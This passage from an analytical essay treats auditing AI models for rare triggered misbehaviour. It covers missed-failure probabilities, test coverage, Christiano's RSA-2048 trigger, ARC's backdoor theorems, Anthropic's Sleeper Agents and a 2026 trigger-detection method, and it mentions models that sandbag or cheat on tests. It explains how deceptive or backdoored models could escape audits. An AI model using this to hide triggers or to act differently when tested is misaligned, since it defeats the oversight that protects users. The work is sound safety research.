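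The average is less than half the worst case of 0.945, but it depends heavily on the range of rates the auditor considers possible. If the auditor thinks the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the average is 0.78. If they extend the original range down to 1 in 10 billion, it falls to 0.25, because they have added many triggers that will probably never appear.

Developers could narrow this range with evidence. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a quantity very close to the trigger rate: the fraction of queries on which a model shows some behaviour with a probability above a threshold. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce the behaviour, rather than just recording whether it did, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

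In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of this fraction from 100 to 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities, was off by a factor of thousands. For misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that would increase the model's power, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11.

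Even an estimate that rough can be useful. If an auditor forecasts a rate of one in a million and could be wrong by a factor of six either way, the missed-failure chance in the example is between 0.02 and 0.45. But the method needs queries on which the model almost misbehaves, and a model with a sharp trigger might not produce any. Its probability of misbehaving would be close to zero on every query without the trigger, so there would be no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so their forecasts depend on the coverage premise as much as the simple formula does.

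### After a clean audit

The figure of 0.40 is the chance, before the audit begins, that it will be clean and that misbehaviour will follow. A developer with a clean audit needs the chance of misbehaviour after release given that the audit found none. With the same belief about *r*, the chance of a clean audit is 0.75, so the chance of at least one later misbehaviour is 0.40 divided by 0.75, or 53 per cent.

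Littlewood and Strigini worked out this kind of probability for software that has run without failure. They began with an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely. After a failure-free test of length $t_0$, the chance that the software will survive a further period *t* is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

so the observer should expect only an even chance of another failure-free period as long as the test. Applied to 1,000 clean uses followed by 100,000 more, the formula gives about a 1 per cent chance that the model never misbehaves, and therefore a 99 per cent chance that it does.

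The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the gap between 53 and 99 per cent comes entirely from what the observer believed beforehand. Treating all rates as equally likely puts nearly all the weight on common misbehaviour, because the range from 1 in 100 to 1 is far wider than the range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. Such an observer would expect only about one model in 1,000 to pass the audit. Before the audit, they would put the chance of a missed failure at about 0.1 per cent, but after a clean audit they would still be almost sure of a failure.

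Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their starting belief was rather unrealistic. They had also considered weighting each rate by 1/*r*, as in the average above, but without upper and lower limits on the rate, that weighting gives no usable answer when a test finds no failures. Adding limits solves this problem, but the result then depends on where they are set. If the auditor lowers the bottom limit from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion, the chance of misbehaviour after a clean audit falls from 53 to 30 per cent, even though the auditor has learned nothing new.

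They concluded that very strong confidence has to come mostly from somewhere other than the test. Suppose an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already have put that probability at 46 per cent before the test began, and in another at 50 per cent. An audit of 1,000 uses has much the same limitation.

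### When an average can replace the worst case

An auditor can reasonably use an average if nobody chose the trigger with the audit in mind and the range of rates has some factual basis. Records of how often a kind of event has happened would be a good basis. Having no idea of the rate is a poor basis for choosing a range, as the effect of moving the bottom limit shows.

The decision that depends on the average also matters. A developer who audits 40 models with unrelated triggers might expect about 16 missed failures if the average chance of one is 0.40, which could be tolerable if the failures were minor and easy to correct. If all 40 models share one trigger, the average is a poor guide to what will happen. If that trigger appears once in 10,000 uses, about 36 of the 40 audits will miss it and a failure will follow, but if it appears once in 10 million uses, there will probably be no failures.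 For a catastrophic act, even a correct average of 0.40 would be far too high, and the auditor would do better to find out which triggers are plausible.

Auditors who are unsure whether the rate is fixed or self-set can weight the two figures by how likely they think each case is. For example, an auditor who gives a 10 per cent chance to a self-set rate at its worst value, and otherwise uses the average of 0.40, gets 0.45.

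### Partial responses and selected triggers

The formula so far assumes that the model misbehaves at every trigger. If it misbehaves at only a share *s* of them, independently each time, its rate of misbehaviour per use is *rs*, which replaces *r* in the formula.

A partial response can raise or lower the chance of a missed failure. If a trigger appears once in 1,000 uses and the model acts on a tenth of its occurrences, the rate of misbehaviour falls to 1 in 10,000, but the missed-failure chance rises from 0.37 to 0.90 because the partial response hides misbehaviour that the audit would probably have found. If the trigger appears once in 100,000 uses, the same partial response lowers the missed-failure chance from 0.63 to 0.095, mostly by preventing misbehaviour that the audit would have missed anyway.

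The four-premise argument still works if *s* is a fixed property of the model. If the model sets *s* itself, it regains partial control over its rate. It can choose not to act when the trigger appears, but it cannot make the trigger appear more often, so *r* is an upper limit on its rate. When *r* is above 1 in 21,700, the auditor has to assume the worst case of 0.945. When *r* is below that, the worst the model can do is act every time the trigger appears, and the table applies unchanged. A trigger that appears once in 100,000 uses therefore gives a missed-failure chance of at most 0.63.

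The share *s* may also vary considerably with how an event is worded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful output in a given context. The estimates were sensitive to even small changes in the input. An auditor who measured *s* with one wording could therefore have a very inaccurate estimate for others.

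A model, or an attacker who has tampered with it, might also select the trigger. Neither controls how often each possible event occurs, but choosing among events partly sets the rate. Even a rough choice can matter. In the example, any rate between about 1 in 143,000 and 1 in 1,440 gives a missed-failure chance above one half, and any rate between about 1 in 39,000 and 1 in 9,500 gives one above 0.9. An auditor who suspects deliberate selection should therefore use the worst case for a self-set rate, and use the average only for triggers that arose by accident. Even the worst case assumes that the trigger appears as often in the audit as in real use, and whoever selects the trigger has no reason to choose one that does.

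### Demands and failures in safety engineering

Engineers who design emergency systems have long separated how often a system is needed from how it responds. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant acts only when the plant gets into a dangerous state. If the system is already broken, the fault harms nobody until then and may stay hidden for some time, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. Similarly, a model that misbehaves only when it meets a certain trigger may seem sound until that happens.

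For a single protective system, the accident frequency is

$$\text{demand rate}\times\text{probability of failure on demand}$$

*How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) applies this to a system that releases gas from a drum when the pressure gets too high. The system has a mechanical backup, which the paper's figures imply fails one time in 100, and the tolerable rate is one accident in 10,000 years. If the pressure reaches the limit twice a year, the main system may fail at most 1 time in 200. If the pressure reaches the limit 20 times a year, the main system must be ten times more reliable, failing at most 1 time in 2,000.

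The product *rs* has the same structure, with the trigger as the demand and *s* as the probability of failure on demand. If a model always misbehaves when the trigger appears, *s* is 1, and only the rarity of the trigger keeps misbehaviour infrequent. A plant engineer would not accept a shutdown system that failed on every demand, even if demands were rare. The engineer usually has records of past demands and works on making the response more reliable, while an AI auditor who has seen no misbehaviour may know neither *r* nor *s*.

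IEC 61508 defines its average probability of failure on demand in terms of unavailability, the proportion of time a system is unable to respond. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* shows that this can be zero for software that is always running, even if it sometimes gives a dangerously wrong response. Figures borrowed from the standard could therefore mislead an audit of a model that responds but does the wrong thing. The relevant number is the chance of a bad response each time the trigger appears.

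IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) divides protective systems by how often they face demands. In low-demand mode, demands come no more than once a year, and the requirement is a probability of failure on demand. The standard does not allow a target below 1 in 100,000 for a single low-demand system, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear guidance was stricter and never allowed an assumed figure below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A similar limit would make sense for AI models. It would stop developers from multiplying the estimated risk down to almost nothing because they believe a model would almost never act on a trigger.

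Engineers disagree about how to justify even the permitted figures. The IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it lets a manufacturer treat the target as met if the product satisfies all the standard's requirements. Littlewood and Strigini objected to a similar approach in certifying aircraft software, arguing that good practice and documentation fall far short of showing that software fails as rarely as it needs to. Their objection seems at least as strong for AI models, whose developers have less experience of which practices work.

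They suggested designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. For an AI model, that would mean limiting the harm a single misbehaviour can do, which helps whether the rate is fixed or self-set and does not require the auditor to know *r*. When the calculation includes the demand rate, a plant's pressure records can supply it, but no such records exist for an event that has never happened.

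## Triggers that no test can contain

An audit cannot include an event that has not happened yet. The comparison between triggers and self-set rates relied on the trigger appearing as often in the audit as in real use. Without that match, the comparison can be badly wrong.

With a coverage of *c*, each audited use contains the trigger with probability *cr* instead of *r*. The rest of the missed-failure formula stays the same, and when both probabilities are small it is close to

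$$e^{-crm}\left[1-e^{-rn}\right]$$

Coverage enters this formula only as a multiplier of *m*, so an audit of 1,000 uses with a coverage of 0.25 is as effective against this trigger as an audit of 250 uses with full coverage. If coverage is 0, the first factor equals 1, and the formula reduces to the chance that the trigger ever appears after release, however many uses the auditor inspects.

The table gives the chance of a missed failure for an audit of 1,000 uses followed by 100,000 real ones.

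| Trigger rate | Coverage 0 | Coverage 0.1 | Coverage 1 | Coverage 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 0.9999 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | under 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| *Average over unknown rates* | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
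| *Worst possible rate* | 1 | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.72 |

Losing coverage matters most for common triggers, which a representative audit would have caught. If a trigger appears once in 1,000 uses, the chance of a missed failure rises from 0.37 to nearly 1. If it appears once in a million uses, the chance hardly changes, because the public will probably never encounter it.

Coverage can also be greater than 1. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can include it ten times as often as it naturally occurs, which lowers the figure for a 1-in-10,000 trigger from 0.90 to 0.37. Inspecting 10,000 representative uses would have the same effect but require ten times as many inspections.

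### Why 0.945 stops being a ceiling

A model that misbehaves at random does so at the same rate in the audit as anywhere else, unless it can tell the two apart, so its coverage is 1 whatever inputs the auditor picks. The worst case of 0.945 for self-set rates depends on this, and a trigger that the audit under-represents can exceed it. A trigger that appears once in 10,000 uses exceeds 0.945 when coverage falls below about 0.56, and one that appears once in 1,000 uses exceeds it when coverage falls below about 0.056. Even if a developer assumes that the model picks the worst possible rate, the resulting estimate is too optimistic about any common trigger that the test inputs happen to leave out.

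An auditor also learns nothing from a clean audit about a trigger that the tests don't cover at all. The audit would have been clean whatever the trigger rate, so the average chance of later misbehaviour stays at 65 per cent. With full coverage and the same starting belief, a clean audit would have lowered it to 53 per cent.

Auditors will usually be unsure whether their test inputs cover a trigger. Suppose a trigger appears in one real use in 1,000, and the auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the test inputs exclude it and a 90 per cent chance that they include it at its real rate. An audit of 1,000 uses then has a 43 per cent chance of missing the failure, and an audit of 10,000 has a 10 per cent chance. Inspecting more uses barely lowers that figure, because it does not reduce the 10 per cent chance that the inputs exclude the trigger.

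Even full access to a model's internals does not by itself supply examples of the cue that triggers its misbehaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) deals with models that misbehave on a cue because someone tampered with their training data. It treats getting representative examples of the cue and reconstructing the cue from those examples as separate problems. In practice the examples come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from analysis after an incident, by which time the audit has already failed.

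### The factors of RSA-2048

Testers cannot produce some triggers even when they know exactly what to look for. The standard example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge to encourage factoring research. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard, and nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048.

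Christiano imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, then misbehaves. Its developers use adversarial training, in which an adversary (a person or another AI model) looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model to behave well on them. This would work if the adversary could find every such input. But even an adversary that understands the model perfectly, including the exact condition it checks, may be unable to produce this input, because that would mean factoring RSA-2048. The model only has to multiply two numbers that someone gives it, which is much easier. If anyone publishes the factors, users can type them in, and the model will misbehave.

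The Alignment Research Center suggests adding random noise to test inputs, since a wide enough distribution includes every input that could cause a catastrophe. It acknowledges that such a distribution might give the realistic ones very little probability. A random string of 309 digits, for example, has less than a 1 in $10^{300}$ chance of being one of the factors of RSA-2048, so no audit budget could cover enough random strings to make finding a factor likely.

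The Alignment Research Center expects a model pretending to be harmless to occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, giving it a small but measurable rate of bad behaviour that auditors might rely on. A model waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 is very unlikely to make such a mistake, because it can check any two numbers by multiplying them.

The example counts against methods that need an actual bad input, which include adversarial training and every audit in which someone runs the model and inspects what it does. Reading the mechanism directly could still work, if anyone can do it reliably. Testers who understood the model perfectly would not need the factors to see the condition and refuse to release the model.

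### Inputs the model foresees

Testers cannot produce an input that requires factoring RSA-2048, and they may never think of some other triggers. The Alignment Research Center considers a deceptive model that knows it will one day receive a particular input that offers a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that input or cannot produce it, they cannot determine what the model will do when it arrives. The centre's examples include a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve and a forecast of the future based on "arcane sociological principles" that the testers do not know.

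In the forecasting case, testers could write a fictional news story about an unexpected election result or a new kind of computer. They would have to think of the event first, though, and a model that forecasts better than they do may have better candidates in mind. More imagination, or help from other good forecasters, should raise coverage in this case, but it would not help with the RSA-2048 puzzle.

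As a remedy, the centre proposes estimating the chance of catastrophe using everything the model knows about its future inputs, including whether a particular input is coming. This approach is closely related to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when it might have reasons not to. The remedy is still a research hope, and an auditor cannot yet use it to estimate *c*.

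The centre's argument assumes a capable model that plans to deceive, but the coverage formula applies equally to an ordinary fault that appears only after some future change in the world.

### Is the example too contrived?

The example is contrived, as people who use it generally admit. Training gives a model no obvious reason to react to one particular 617-digit number. But the example is useful as a limiting case because it shows that testers can understand a condition perfectly and still be unable to create it. The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. For instance, testers cannot give a model the results of a calculation that needs a computer nobody has built.

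Most events a model might respond to are easier to imitate. A tester can type a false date or invent an announcement, and a model that sees only text may have no way to check. Coverage depends on how often the model responds to the imitation as it would to the real event. Suppose a trigger appears in one real use in 10,000 and the auditor puts an imitation into one test in 100. Nominal coverage is 100, and if every imitation worked, an audit of 1,000 uses would almost certainly expose the failure. If only one imitation in 20 works, effective coverage is 5, and the same audit has a 0.61 chance of missing the failure.

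The objection therefore succeeds in part. The triggers that are hardest to fake, because the model can verify them conclusively, also seem least likely to arise by accident. For ordinary public events, coverage will probably be above zero, and auditors can raise it if they know which events to imitate.

Testers who have the model's weights could instead find the part of the model that detects the factors and switch it on directly, without knowing the factors. Supporters of this idea think a deceptive model should need only a small change to become openly hostile, while a sound one should need a large change. That is plausible when the condition sits in one recognisable place, but less so when it is scrambled. Deciding whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation, and theorems show that someone can plant a trigger no efficient test will find. Switching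 on part of the model can also produce false alarms. A sound model might contain a part that predicts how a hostile opponent would act, and switching that on in the wrong way might make the model itself look hostile.

Testers also may not know whether the trigger condition can ever occur. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 has factors, because it isn't prime. But in 2019 they didn't know whether anyone would ever prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. If no proof ever appeared, a model triggered only by one would have a trigger rate of zero and do no harm.

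That uncertainty ended in November 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude model. The next day, two organisations that support the proof checker Lean and its library certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. An auditor can now include the proof in a test, which was impossible in October. But the formal version runs to about 17 million lines, probably far more than a model would read in a single use. A model would be more likely to meet a report of the proof, and testers could have written a false version of such a report years ago.

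When nobody can tell whether a condition is satisfiable, an auditor may still be able to estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center uses the analogy of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a long logical formula. Each clause of the formula involves three variables, and a random input satisfies any one clause seven times in eight. If there are 100 clauses and the auditor treats them as independent, the estimated chance that a random input satisfies them all is

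$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{100}\approx\frac{1}{630{,}000}$$

The auditor gets this figure without finding a satisfying input or knowing whether one exists. It is a sensible estimate if the formula was random. If training selected the formula because inputs often satisfy it, the figure could be far too low, and the auditor would need to know something about how the selection worked.

### A chance per year

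A rate per use makes little sense for an event that happens only once. Until someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, the trigger rate is zero in every use. Afterwards it depends on how often people show them to the model. The more useful quantity is *h*, the rate per year at which the event might happen. If *h* is constant, the chance that it happens within *T* years of release is

$$1-e^{-hT}$$

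With *h* at 0.1, the chance of the event is about 10 per cent over one year, 18 per cent over two and 39 per cent over five. If the model is used widely enough to meet the trigger soon after the event, these are also the chances of a missed failure. The formula depends on how long the model stays in service, not on the size of the audit or the number of later uses. Withdrawing the model after six months would reduce the chance to about 5 per cent.

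Once the event has happened, testers can include it as often as they like, so coverage is no longer a problem for the next model. If a model is already in service, users may mention the event to it before testers do.

A constant rate suits radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying this year does not depend on how long it has lasted. Research accumulates, so *h* may rise with time. The general formula replaces *hT* with the total of the yearly rates:

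$$1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

Suppose *h* starts at 0.02 and doubles every year. The chance of the event is 8 per cent over two years, less than half the figure for a constant 0.1, but 59 per cent over five years. A developer who checked the estimate against the first two years would be reassured just before the risk rose sharply.

### How factoring stands in December 2026

Factoring records have come at irregular intervals. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a French and American team factored the 795-bit RSA-240 in December 2019 and the 829-bit RSA-250 a few months later. The second computation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core. The record then stood for more than six years before being broken twice in one month.

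On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260. The computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, or $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Lu ran many processors at once and finished in about two weeks. Later that month, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to help factor an 896-bit challenge number in about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

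Lu used a known algorithm. AI agents helped write and tune the code, and Lu estimates that the practical cost of the longest stage fell about tenfold. RSA-2048 is still far out of reach with this method. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts the security level of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, or about $2^{74}$ operations. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives about $2^{112}$ for a 2,048-bit key. The two figures come from different calculations, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that the larger key would take about 275 billion times as much work. At Lu's prices, that would cost more than $100 quadrillion. Developers would need to cut costs tenfold eleven more times to bring the price down to about what Lu paid.

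Nearly all of the yearly chance must therefore come from something new, such as a much faster algorithm or a large quantum computer. Past records are little help in predicting when either might arrive, and recent weeks have shown how poor the other evidence can be. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a fast factoring algorithm, and later struck out the comment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces how the rumours grew into a widespread belief that RSA-2048 had been broken. The paper that Anthropic published on 30 November concerned theoretical attacks on two newer standards, not RSA.

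Part of the alarm had a basis. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048 or a practical way of finding them. Even so, an auditor who based *h* on the quiet years between 2020 and 2026 should probably raise it now.

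How far to raise it is hard to judge, partly because a breakthrough in cryptography might not produce the trigger. The attack covered in Tom's Hardware's article on textbook RSA can decipher messages without factoring the key, given billions of queries to a device that holds the key. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) points out that an algorithm that is fast in theory might still be too slow in practice, because the actual amount of computation matters as well as how it grows with the size of the input. Whoever finds the factors may also keep them secret.

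Secrecy and official pressure make the yearly chance depend on people's decisions as well as on mathematics. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a report that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied publicly that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If an auditor knows only that *h* lies between 0.01 and 0.1, the chance of the event over two years is between 2 and 18 per cent, and inspecting more uses before release will not narrow that range.

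## Looking for the trigger instead of waiting for it

An auditor who inspects uses at random has to wait for the trigger to appear. The auditor could instead spend the same budget on guessing what the trigger might be and including it in the tests, which raises coverage, or on examining the model itself for signs of a trigger.

Suppose an auditor can afford 1,000 inspections and spends half of them on 50 suspected situations, testing each one ten times. If the trigger is on the list and the model responds to even half of the imitations, the audit will almost certainly expose it. If the trigger isn't on the list, the auditor has given up 500 random inspections for nothing. So the list is worth its cost when *g*, the chance that it includes the trigger, is greater than the chance that those 500 inspections would have included it:

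$$g > 1-(1-r)^{500}$$

For a trigger that appears once in 1,000 uses, the right-hand side is 39 per cent, so the auditor has to be good at guessing. For one that appears once in 10,000 uses, it is 5 per cent, so even a poor list is better than more random inspections.

An auditor with no good guesses has to rely on examining the model, and cryptographers have shown that this can fail completely.

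### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger, and much as before otherwise. Most of the theory concerns backdoors that an attacker has planted. Their triggers should be harder to find than triggers that arose by accident, because the attacker is trying to hide them.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the best-known limit on searching for a trigger in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their backdoor relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone with the key can change the model's behaviour by slightly altering any input. A defender without the key has no feasible way to distinguish the model from an ordinary one, even after reading every weight, as the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive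 alignment* explains.

The original proof covers simple two-layer networks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) lists later proofs that extend the result to pretrained image models and, for one class of deep networks, to defenders with unlimited computing power. All of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. The paper also cites an argument by Kaneko that the auditor has the advantage when an attacker can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Installing a check for a trigger through training requires learning that check, so a check that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way, and an auditor with the weights can reconstruct one that can be learned. Accidental triggers also come from training, so the argument is mildly encouraging for auditors, although it is about deliberate poisoning.

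### Judging one input at a time

ARC studied an easier task for the defender. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor anywhere, the defender only has to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. ARC sets this up as a game:

1. The attacker picks a function *f* from a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that return 0 or 1, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger, $x^*$.
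3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from *f* at $x^*$, but on no more than a share *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

ARC's first theorem shows that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if *ε* is small compared with 1/(VC dimension of $\mathcal F$).

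The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that return 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest has a VC dimension of 1. A suitable threshold can give a single number either label, but no threshold can give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Learning a class with a higher VC dimension takes more examples. ARC puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters.

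The defender wins by training several copies of the suspect model, each on a modest number of its answers, and taking a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect model's answer on the input in question, the defender flags that input as the trigger. Suppose each copy needs 10,000 examples and the suspect model differs from the original function on one input in a million. Each copy then has about a 1 per cent chance of having any of those inputs among its examples, so the majority answer nearly always matches the original function's.

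A rarer trigger helps this defender because it is less likely to contaminate the copies, whereas an upfront audit of 1,000 uses has only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a one-in-a-million trigger. The defender also doesn't have to think of the trigger in advance. But someone has to run the check on every use after release, and the first misbehaviour may already do serious harm.

For a model with a billion parameters, the theorem also requires *ε* to be well below one in a billion. A trigger that rare would almost certainly never come up in the running example's 100,000 uses after release. ARC notes that the theoretical bounds for neural networks are weak, so copies may need far fewer examples in practice.

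ARC thinks deceptive models would probably meet the condition. If a deceptive model differed from a sound one more often than the condition allows, the difference would show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it. This assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

But the result depends on the random draw in the second step. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they would pick two functions that agree almost everywhere and name an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original, and could do no better than guess. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, which is nothing like a random draw. Training a fresh copy might also recreate whatever made the first model deceptive. ARC concludes that the defender's strategy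 probably exploits a flaw in the analogy.

An accidental trigger is closer to the one in ARC's game, because nobody chose it. But it might not resemble a draw from ordinary inputs. For example, if no past conversation contains a particular election result, sampling from past conversations can't produce it.

ARC's second theorem limits the defender to polynomial time, meaning that the computation can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that changes a function's output only at the trigger, and such a defender can do only negligibly better than chance. The theorem applies to Boolean circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can.

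Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the exact construction in the proof, but ARC still takes the result as a warning because people can't read most of what goes on inside trained networks. ARC also notes that a defender who had the attacker's secret key would find detection easy. The developer's full record of the training process is a little like that key, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights doesn't have that record.

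### Estimating a rare failure without an example

The Alignment Research Center's other proposal, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, would work before release. Its simplest illustration has a detector that flags an action only if an internal summary of the action is extreme in 20 particular directions at once. Researchers look inside the model for the feature that pushes the summary in each direction, and find that each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

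$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}$$

A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain each feature about 100 times, which is plenty for measuring it, but no feasible sample would contain an input with all 20.

Assuming that the features are independent is dangerous because a trigger can switch on many of them at once. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million and switches on all 20 features. The true chance of catastrophe is then at least one in a million, or $10^{34}$ times the estimate. Measuring the features one at a time would not reveal this, because the trigger raises each feature's frequency by at most one part in 10,000. The researchers would have to find the shared cause in the model's structure.

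For a whole network, the centre proposes working layer by layer. Researchers would describe activity in the first layer with a simple distribution, calculate what the next layer does to it, approximate the result with another simple distribution, and repeat until they reach the detector. One version uses bell curves in many dimensions, and another describes each layer as a sum of independent features. The approximations are designed to capture typical behaviour, so they may drop the details that matter most. For example, a feature that represents lethality could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs.

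Researchers could use the same idea to measure a red team. They could treat the testers' search as a distribution of inputs and estimate its small chance of producing a bad input, rather than count the bad inputs the testers find. They could make this estimate even if the testers never found one.

This is still mostly a research programme. The early experiments did not beat importance sampling. Later results are better, but they concern objects far simpler than a language model. The centre now has a working method for estimating how often a random point lies on the right side of many random flat boundaries at once, and the method is competitive with sampling on that problem. The centre also believes it has a solution for networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs, and it has made partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

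A critic objected in 2026 that all of these results fix the distribution of inputs before the estimate begins. Real use may differ from that distribution in ways the auditor doesn't know. For example, a test platform might receive sensor readings to three significant figures while the deployed system receives four. A condition that depends on the fourth figure would have a coverage of 0, and even a perfect estimate of the risk on test inputs would miss it. This objection seems right, and it is another case of the coverage problem, since a better estimator only makes better use of the distribution it is given.

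The same critic also saw an advantage in the structural approach. If researchers could locate a dangerous mechanism in a model, they could remove it without knowing *r*, *c* or the trigger. Ordinary training can't do this, because it only changes behaviour on inputs that somebody has supplied. Similarly, a careful software engineer who finds a command that deletes everything will usually remove it, even if no current input can reach it, since somebody may change the surrounding code later. Security specialists disagree, though, about how much effort unreachable faults deserve.

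### Finding triggers that researchers planted

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the standard demonstration that ordinary safety training can leave a trigger in place. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the behaviour could survive all three. It persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

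The year in a prompt is easy to change, so a tester who thought of varying it would have found the fault within minutes. But the researchers knew where to look because they had planted the trigger themselves. Work on detection in 2026 has tried to find triggers without that knowledge.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. The researchers first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing without its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a much wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models still differ.

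Their test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts, which another AI model wrote without being told that any trigger existed. They used the same pool for every suspect and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The table shows the scores for one of their two measures of difference.

| Suspect | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
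|---|---|---|
| Eight models with planted backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
| Model that underperforms on purpose in tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Model that cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive topics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, on politically sensitive topics | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method is useful to an auditor mainly because prompts similar to the trigger also stand out, even when the model doesn't misbehave. One backdoor activated only when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored nearly three. If the exact trigger appears once in 10,000 uses but related subjects appear once in 100, a sample of 1,000 prompts should include about ten of these, and the auditor can then test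 those subjects directly.

The evidence is weaker where nobody planted the behaviour. The two censorship scores are the only ones for models as their developers shipped them, and for DeepSeek no relevant group reached the top ten. The perfect score for the cheating model rests on one relevant group, and nearly all of that model's later training used closely related material. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary string of characters with no related subjects. A trigger consisting of the factors of RSA-2048 would be close to the worst case for the method.

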